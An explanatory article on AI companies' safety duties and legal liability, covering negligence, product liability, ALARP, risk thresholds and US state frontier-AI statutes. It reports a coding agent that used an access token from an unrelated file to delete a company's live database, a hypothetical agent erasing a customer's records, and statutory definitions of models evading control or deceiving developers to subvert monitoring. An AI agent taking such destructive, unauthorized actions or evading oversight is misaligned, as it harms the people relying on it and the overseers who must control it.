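# Safety Duties and Legal Liability of AI Companies

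## What are safety duties and legal liability, and who bears them?

Companies that build or supply artificial intelligence have two kinds of legal obligation to the people their products might hurt. A safety duty requires a company to take stated precautions, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting a dangerous incident, and the company can breach it even if no harm follows. Liability requires a company to answer for harm that has already happened, usually by paying compensation. Most safety duties come from statutes. Liability law is mostly older and, in the United States, comes largely from tort law, the mainly judge-made rules that let an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

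Only people and organisations can bear safety duties or legal liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under current tort doctrine, though there are proposals to change this. It cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone, so a court has to trace responsibility to a person or company. Even so, 36% of the 199 Americans who served as mock jurors in the study assigned some fault to the AI system itself before the researchers told them that the law rules this out. "AI entities" here means the companies and people behind AI systems, not the systems themselves.

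### Before the harm and after it

Lawyers call rules that operate before an injury *ex ante* and those that operate afterwards *ex post*. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the AI law research institute LawAI, puts the choice between them first among the factors that shape a policy's design.

An article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, describes the ex ante approach to frontier AI, in which legislatures and agencies set safety standards, and officials then monitor companies and bring enforcement actions against those that fall short. A licensing regime is stricter and requires a company to get permission before it develops or releases certain systems. American drug regulation works this way. According to an essay from LawAI, the difficulty is that officials must separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones in advance, while the underlying assessments are still disputed. A court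 hearing a claim for damages can avoid much of that dispute because an injury has already occurred. But this means someone must be injured first, and the defendant may not have enough money to pay for the harm.

A company's safety duties are separate from its liability for harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A developer that publishes nothing breaches the Act even if its model has never hurt anyone. Publishing everything on time doesn't prevent a developer from losing a lawsuit to someone its model injured, unless a statute gives it a specific protection.

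The word "duty" causes some confusion because negligence law has its own duty, the duty of care. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it abandoned in early 2025, defined this as "a required standard of conduct" for avoiding damage to interests such as life and property (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). A duty of care usually doesn't come with a list of precautions. Like a safety duty, it exists before an accident, but people normally can't claim compensation until damage has occurred.

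### Who enforces them

Regulators enforce many safety duties. In the United States, the most active one so far is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can open a case without an injured customer coming forward. In October 2026 it was planning to question executives at leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about dangers to consumers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reads this as a warning that whoever gave an agent its instructions and authority will be held responsible.

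An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state, or of the country, and can sue on the public's behalf. New York's RAISE Act, a safety statute for frontier models, relies on the state's attorney general for enforcement. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), written while the Act was still a bill, doubted that state attorneys general have the technical expertise to oversee such systems. The penalties they collect go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation generally has to bring a private lawsuit and prove the case.

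Some statutes combine safety duties with legal liability. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, programs that people use for friendship or romance, sets rules for operators and lets certain injured people sue when an operator breaks them. The same breach can then lead to both action by officials and compensation for the injured person.

Prosecutors bring criminal charges, which can end in a fine or prison and usually require proof of a guilty state of mind. That requirement is hard to apply when software carried out the harmful act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) examines defences open to a developer, including that it followed accepted professional practice and so did not act recklessly, or that a user "jailbroke" the model (tricked it out of its safety restrictions) and so broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow the jailbreaking defence only for sophisticated attacks,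 since otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that consumer-protection liability covers what a company's autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking statutes may not be so broad.

### Negligence, strict liability and defect

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that real damage resulted. *Negligence Torts*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the example of a careless worker who drops a bucket of paint on a homeowner's car. The worker owed the homeowner the care that a reasonable professional would take, did not take it, and ruined the car. If the bucket had landed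 on the worker's own car, the worker would have been just as careless, but the homeowner would have had no claim because they would have lost nothing.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the careless act, and that it was a foreseeable result of that kind of carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues explained this to their mock jurors with the example of a surgeon who operates with unwashed hands and whose patient dies of an infection. Washing would have prevented the infection, and infection is a foreseeable result of not washing.

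For AI companies, breach is likely to be the difficult element to prove in a negligence claim. A court asks what precautions a reasonably prudent person would have taken, given the foreseeable risks, the severity of the potential harm and the burden of the safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that courts will hold developers to a higher standard than everyday users, as they do other experts. Yet Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software companies at all, because the standard of care for software developers is hard to define.

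Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. It applies to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and in part to the sale of products. A person injured by a product must still show that it was defective, meaning less safe than the law entitles people to expect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American courts adopted this regime in the mid-twentieth century because injured consumers could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside a factory.

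American product liability law recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning, but liability is now truly strict only for manufacturing defects. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's own design, following the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that a claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design to prove a design defect, and to the lack of an adequate warning to prove a warning defect, so the argument returns to what a careful company would have done. AI cases will mostly involve design or warning defects, because copies of a model are normally identical and a harmful answer seldom comes from one bad copy.

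American product liability law may not cover AI. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. European Union legislation treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

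### The parties, and a set of deleted records

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping firm that stores invoices and payroll files for small businesses subscribes to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a much larger company's language model. An employee of the bookkeeping firm tells the agent to free space on a full server, and the agent deletes six years of records belonging to one customer, a joinery. The joinery can no longer show who owes it money, and a carpenter who works for it on contract goes unpaid.

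| Party | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (EU law: provider) | Builds a model and supplies it under its own name | The company behind the language model |
| Company building on the model | Adds instructions, tools and an interface, and sells the result; it is the developer of that product | The software company that sells the agent |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own business or public activity | The bookkeeping firm |
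| User | Gives the system its task | The firm's employee |
| Bystander | Suffers harm without having used the system or dealt with the companies behind it | The carpenter |

The joinery is the deployer's customer. It has a contract with the bookkeeping firm but none with the software company or the model developer, and it may not have known that an agent was handling its files. One company often fills several of these roles, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

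Real cases resemble this one. Brinsa reports that in late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season from a production server.

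AI fits the older legal categories badly. After an accident with ordinary software, an expert can often find the faulty instruction a programmer wrote, but an AI model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody wrote the step that did the damage. General-purpose systems can therefore act in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended, which is why *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds it unclear who should be liable. Developers also update a model after release, and companies downstream rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, so the version that caused the harm may be gone before anyone can examine it. Several firms also shape each output. The deletion at the bookkeeping firm, for example, reflects one company's training, another's instructions, the access the firm granted and an employee's hasty request. Still, courts already have ways of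 dealing with opaque technology and shared fault, including strict liability and vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for an employee.

The bookkeeping firm is the obvious first party for the joinery to sue. It had promised to look after the records, it gave the agent the power to erase them, and it would normally be liable for its employee's carelessness too. But its contract may cap what it has to pay, and a small firm may have little money to pay with.

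The software company could have made its agent ask before deleting anything. Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors a similar case, in which an agent trying to fix one business's slow website deletes another business's data from their shared server. In their scenario, the AI company had no obligation to check who owned the data but could easily have built in a request for consent. The user could also have prevented the loss by mentioning the other business's files, as could the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. One common principle, which LawAI includes among its design factors, places responsibility on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. This principle does not decide the joinery's case, because a backup by the bookkeeping firm and a confirmation step by the software company would each have cost very little, and the confirmation step would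 also have protected all the software company's other customers.

Contracts complicate the claim further. Hyperdimensional notes that software companies sell their products "as is" and disclaim all liability in their terms of service. The bookkeeping firm accepted such terms, but the joinery did not. In the nineteenth century, the lack of a contract would have defeated most claims like the joinery's. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, made it possible for people who had bought nothing from a manufacturer to sue it for negligence, as another article in Lawfare recounts. But negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan stresses, so the joinery would have to argue that deleted files are damaged property. The carpenter, who has lost only money, has an even weaker claim.

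The model developer was least directly involved in the accident and probably has the most money. It never saw the records and did not choose what the agent could access. But after PocketOS, any developer would struggle to argue that such a deletion was unforeseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply ordinary product-defect rules where an AI system works as a bounded tool, and other rules where it has wider authority to plan. An agent told only to free some space could fit either description. Much may depend on the activity logs, which the companies hold rather than the joinery. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts treat inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design.

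The companies may already have agreed how to share the cost of whatever the joinery recovers. Nguyen and colleagues regard the split between a model's developer and the firm deploying it as mostly a matter for contract law. The safety duties may not help the joinery at all. Frontier statutes such as California's address catastrophic risks, which don't include a lost set of invoices, so the model developer could have complied fully with the statute. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* described the question of who answers to consumers for an agent's mistakes as "wide open".

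## How can a law say how safe is safe enough?

A legislature that wanted to prevent losses like the joinery's could write the duty in four ways. It could order software companies to make their agents ask before deleting anything. It could set a maximum rate of wrongful deletions and leave the method to each company. It could require each company to study how its agent might destroy data, then write and follow a plan to prevent this. Or it could require each company to make such losses as unlikely as is reasonably practicable, and to prove it has done so if a regulator asks.

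Older industries have tried all of these, usually in combination. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a company's work they control. "Technology-based" rules prescribe what the company does, "performance-based" rules limit the harm that results, and "management-based" rules govern how the company plans. British safety law relies heavily on general goals that a company must show it has met.

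### Prescribed measures and performance targets

British potteries once used glazes containing raw lead, which poisoned many of their workers. Manufacturers then developed glazes that release far less lead, and the law made these compulsory. By 2001, when Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, very few pottery workers had enough lead in their blood to need suspending from work.

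A prescribed measure, such as a guard on a machine, is easy to check because it is either there or not. HSE expects the guard to be there however briefly the machine runs. Prescription also works where nobody can calculate the risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, uses it for emergency lighting and escape equipment. According to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to estimate its probability, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

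Rules that prescribe specific safety measures suit only industries where firms are similar and technology changes little. In other industries, the same rule is too strict for some firms and too lax for others, and a firm that must install one device has little reason to look for a better one. A law that required AI agents to ask before deleting files would not cover an agent that overwrites them.

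A performance target sets the result and leaves the method open. A limit on the concentration of a chemical in workplace air, for example, lets an employer choose between better ventilation, an enclosed process and a safer substance. Coglianese and Lazer expect this to cost less than prescribing a method in most cases, if the regulator can measure the result. An inspector can sample the air in a workshop, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster, and a company whose risk was a hundred times that limit could operate for decades without an accident. Even for chemicals, HSE found that the data seldom show how likely illness is at a given level of exposure, so officials set many limits partly by what good practice could achieve.

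### Required planning

American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a management-based duty called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A processor must list what could contaminate the food at each stage, find the points where it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point. It must then check that the limits are met, correct any breach and its cause, and keep records. The processor chooses the limits and methods without prior approval, but inspectors can read the plan and records and take their own samples.

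Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for this kind of duty is strongest when regulators can't easily measure results and firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI meets both conditions, which helps explain why some legislatures have required developers to publish and follow frontier AI frameworks instead of giving them a list of safeguards.

The chemical industry has a stricter version. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The American workplace safety regulator afterwards required firms handling dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process. They must also write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency has a similar rule to protect the public, and its inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a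 firm is following its own plan.

Without that last check, a duty to plan can produce plans but little change in what firms do. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The law did not require firms to carry out their plans, and it kept the plans from the public. Its supporters hoped that firms would find savings once they had to look for them. That is plausible where a precaution saves the firm money, but a firm has no such reason to adopt one that protects only outsiders. The regulator also has to judge whether a plan is good, often without an agreed standard of good management.

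### "Reasonably practicable"

The leading British case on general safety goals is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary from a legal advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

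The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" meant something narrower than "physically possible". Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and was excused only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Regulators now usually express the same test as a duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

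HSE tells its inspectors to ignore whether a particular company can afford a precaution, since otherwise a struggling firm could legally run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. Where several options pass the test, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Most companies never do this weighing themselves, because HSE accepts established good practice as the normal way to comply. But a measure doesn't count as good practice just because a whole industry uses it. If a court applied the same principle to AI, a developer could not defend a weak safeguard just by showing that its competitors used it too.

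The strength of ALARP is that the duty grows stricter without a new statute. When a new technique becomes reasonably practicable, companies must adopt it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* acknowledges the drawback that someone has to exercise judgement in each case. A company may not learn that it judged wrongly until it is prosecuted or sued. Critics also complain that the test is vague, encourages excessive caution and discourages innovation.

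Suppose a chemical company could remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 20 people, at a cost of £100,000 a year. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the expected benefit is:

20 × £2,000,000 × 1/1,000 = £40,000 a year

The measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs £100,000 and its benefit is worth £40,000. Under ALARP, the company multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor to find the most it may have to spend. A factor of 3 gives a limit of £120,000, so the law requires the measure.

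How much a company must spend depends heavily on the factor, and HSE has no formula for setting it. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The company in the example could refuse to spend more than £80,000 if the factor were 2, but would have to spend up to £400,000 if it were 10.

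An error in the probability matters just as much. If the true chance of the accident is 1 in 3,000, the benefit falls to about £13,300 and a factor of 3 no longer justifies the expense. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. The checklist's worked example is an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. At 2003 values, eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, so even a factor of 10 would justify spending only about £93,000 in total. HSE does not let a company rely on such a calculation alone, or use one to avoid good practice or justify an intolerable risk.

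### Numbers from other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. It will not normally allow an unacceptable risk, whatever the benefits. A tolerable risk may continue if the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and a broadly acceptable risk seldom needs further action. HSE treats a risk to an individual worker as tolerable up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both workers and the public.

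These numbers are guidelines, and HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". The death rate in British construction in 1999–2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. People can also object to a risk when the average is low. Domestic and other gas accidents killed roughly one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, but HSE took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants to save money on safety checks.

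Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE treats an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Officials derived that figure from a political decision by ministers, who had judged the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to be just tolerable after improvements. If the limit varies in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 2,000 a year for an accident killing 20. The company in the worked example would then have to reduce its 1-in-1,000 risk even if the cost were grossly disproportionate.

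Aviation uses a much smaller number because it measures something different. The FAA expects each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, and assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. Dividing that target by 100 gives one in a billion for each condition.

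A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by flying one aircraft. Engineers calculate it from component failure rates and the ways failures can combine. The FAA does not accept the calculation alone as sufficient proof. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it asks manufacturers to justify their data and assumptions. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, it accepts evidence of a disciplined development process designed to catch errors.

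Factories, railways and medical devices use a related idea from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes it, and IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The engineer decides how much this function has to reduce the risk and assigns it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the corresponding failure rates:

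| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

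HSE doesn't accept claims of anything better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

The figures make most sense for parts that wear out at random, because engineers can count how often they fail. A mistake in a software specification or code, by contrast, is there from the start and appears in every copy whenever the right conditions arise. The IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents which traced 44% to the specification, and more than 60% to faults present before the system entered service. Nobody can directly measure failure rates as low as these for software, so in practice a higher SIL means more rigorous development. AI models fail in the same way as other software. A second copy of a model does not protect against a mistake by the first, because it will tend to make the same one.

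### Thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think regulators should explore setting numbers like these for frontier AI, but should not yet base decisions on them alone. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a rule might forbid a company to release a model that raises, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance of a cyberattack causing a set amount of damage.

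A capability threshold is instead based on what the model can do. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has added particular safeguards. Testers can investigate this ability directly, whereas the risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, what else they need, and how well society is prepared. A compute threshold is cruder still, because it is based only on the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to select models for closer scrutiny.

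Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to serious harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would test its models against it. When the paper was written, companies were already setting capability thresholds, but mostly by asking whether a capability could lead to disaster, with little attention to how likely this was. As a result, nobody could tell whether a threshold was much too strict or much too lax.

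Fixing an acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to spend heavily on a model and then decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate separate steps in an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. However, errors can multiply when separate estimates are combined. If an attack has five steps and each estimate is three times too low, the combined probability is 243 times too low.

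The estimates are so uncertain for several reasons. Aviation engineers can draw on decades of component failures, while AI has had few incidents and none of the worst kind. Researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail, and can't list every route to catastrophe for a technology with so many uses. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about the people who might misuse them, so neither has all the relevant knowledge. The baseline is also disputed. The estimated risk that a new model adds will be lower if the baseline includes dangerous models that competitors have already released, and every company could then cite its competitors' reckless releases to justify a reckless release of its own.

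Even with better estimates, lawmakers would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Other industries offer no consensus on this. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. It is also unclear how to count the benefits. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to measure benefit, but a scientific discovery made with AI may earn the AI's developer very little.

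For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible advice for a company, but a regulator can't easily punish a company for giving thresholds too little weight. They also suggest requiring a company to notify the regulator or run further tests if a model's estimated risk crosses the threshold, which would be easier to enforce. A mistaken estimate would then do less harm than if the number alone decided whether the company could release the model. But this duty doesn't help if the company's estimate is too low to trigger it.

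### Management standards and unsafe products

Lawmakers often leave the details of a duty to technical standards. A standard has no legal force by itself, but a statute can refer to it, as EU law does with harmonised standards. A regulator or court can also treat a standard as evidence of good practice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers how widely a standard has been accepted before relying on it as such evidence.

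The best-known standards for managing AI risk concern the company's procedures. ISO 31000, a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization, advises any kind of organisation to identify risks, analyse them, compare them with criteria chosen in advance, and treat those that exceed the criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, including risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

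None of the three fixes a maximum acceptable risk for an AI model. NIST recommends that companies define their own "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found that it gives little guidance on how to do so. A developer could therefore identify a serious danger, record it properly, find that it falls within a generous tolerance, and release the model. An auditor might find nothing wrong with the procedure, and the company could hold a certificate for its management system while selling an unsafe product.

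That objection is a strong reason not to treat certification as proof of safety, but it doesn't make the standards useless. A company that has never looked for a danger is unlikely to control it, and records of what it knew can help investigators later. Aviation and IEC 61508 also rely on process where testing can't establish safety, though they tie the process to stated functions and failure targets. Some regulators go further and require a safety case, in which the company must argue from evidence that its particular system is safe enough. American food law also sets requirements for the product itself. A meat processor that ships contaminated food can violate the HACCP rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe, even if its plan is complete.

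## What must AI developers do under United States law?

No federal statute specifies what precautions frontier developers must take, so most of their safety duties come from state law. California's legislature made the most ambitious attempt to impose such duties in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, build in a way to shut each model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

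Newsom then convened a working group, which recommended that the state start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The legislature turned this advice into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 53 contains no general duty of care, no ban on unreasonably risky releases, and no shutdown or audit requirement.

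### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties and the fines apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law, but the state could not fine it under the Act.

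A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
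5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding which changes to a model are large enough to need new disclosures
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out
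10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The statute does not prescribe an answer on any of them, but a company must comply with the answers it publishes. It must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

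Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to read or approve the report before the model's release.

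SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because the law treats a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

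SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The fine is trivial for the biggest developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit probably deters them more.

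### Which dangers count

Nearly all of these duties depend on two definitions. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will "materially contribute" to one of two results. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

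- provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon
- engages in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also covers only harm from a "single incident," so a chatbot that drove 60 users to injure themselves in 60 separate conversations would probably fall outside it, even if the injuries were foreseeable.

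A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

| What happened | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | It "results in death or bodily injury" |
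| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Nothing further, but the harm must come from a catastrophic risk as defined above |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | It causes "death or bodily injury" |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

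SB 53 would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of a leading model until someone was hurt as a result. Nor would the developer have to report a model that escaped onto outside servers and ran there for weeks, unless it injured someone, caused a catastrophe or deceived the developer in the way the table describes. The same is true of a cyberattack by AI agents, such as the one over which California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, and the developer judges whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

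SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, under which stolen weights count if the theft leads to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't add to what the company must report.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have followed it closely. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the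 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the bill's main provisions with California's definitions and duties.

Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three states' laws use the same computing threshold, the same $500 million revenue threshold and almost identical definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

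| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state | Same as California |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
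| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
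| Private right to sue | None for breach of the safety duties; only the attorney general can recover fines | Expressly none | Expressly none |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. The rest of the Act, including the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Published guides disagree about these dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 for transparency and incident reports too. New York's original Act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amended text published by the New York State Senate sets the date at 1 January 2027.

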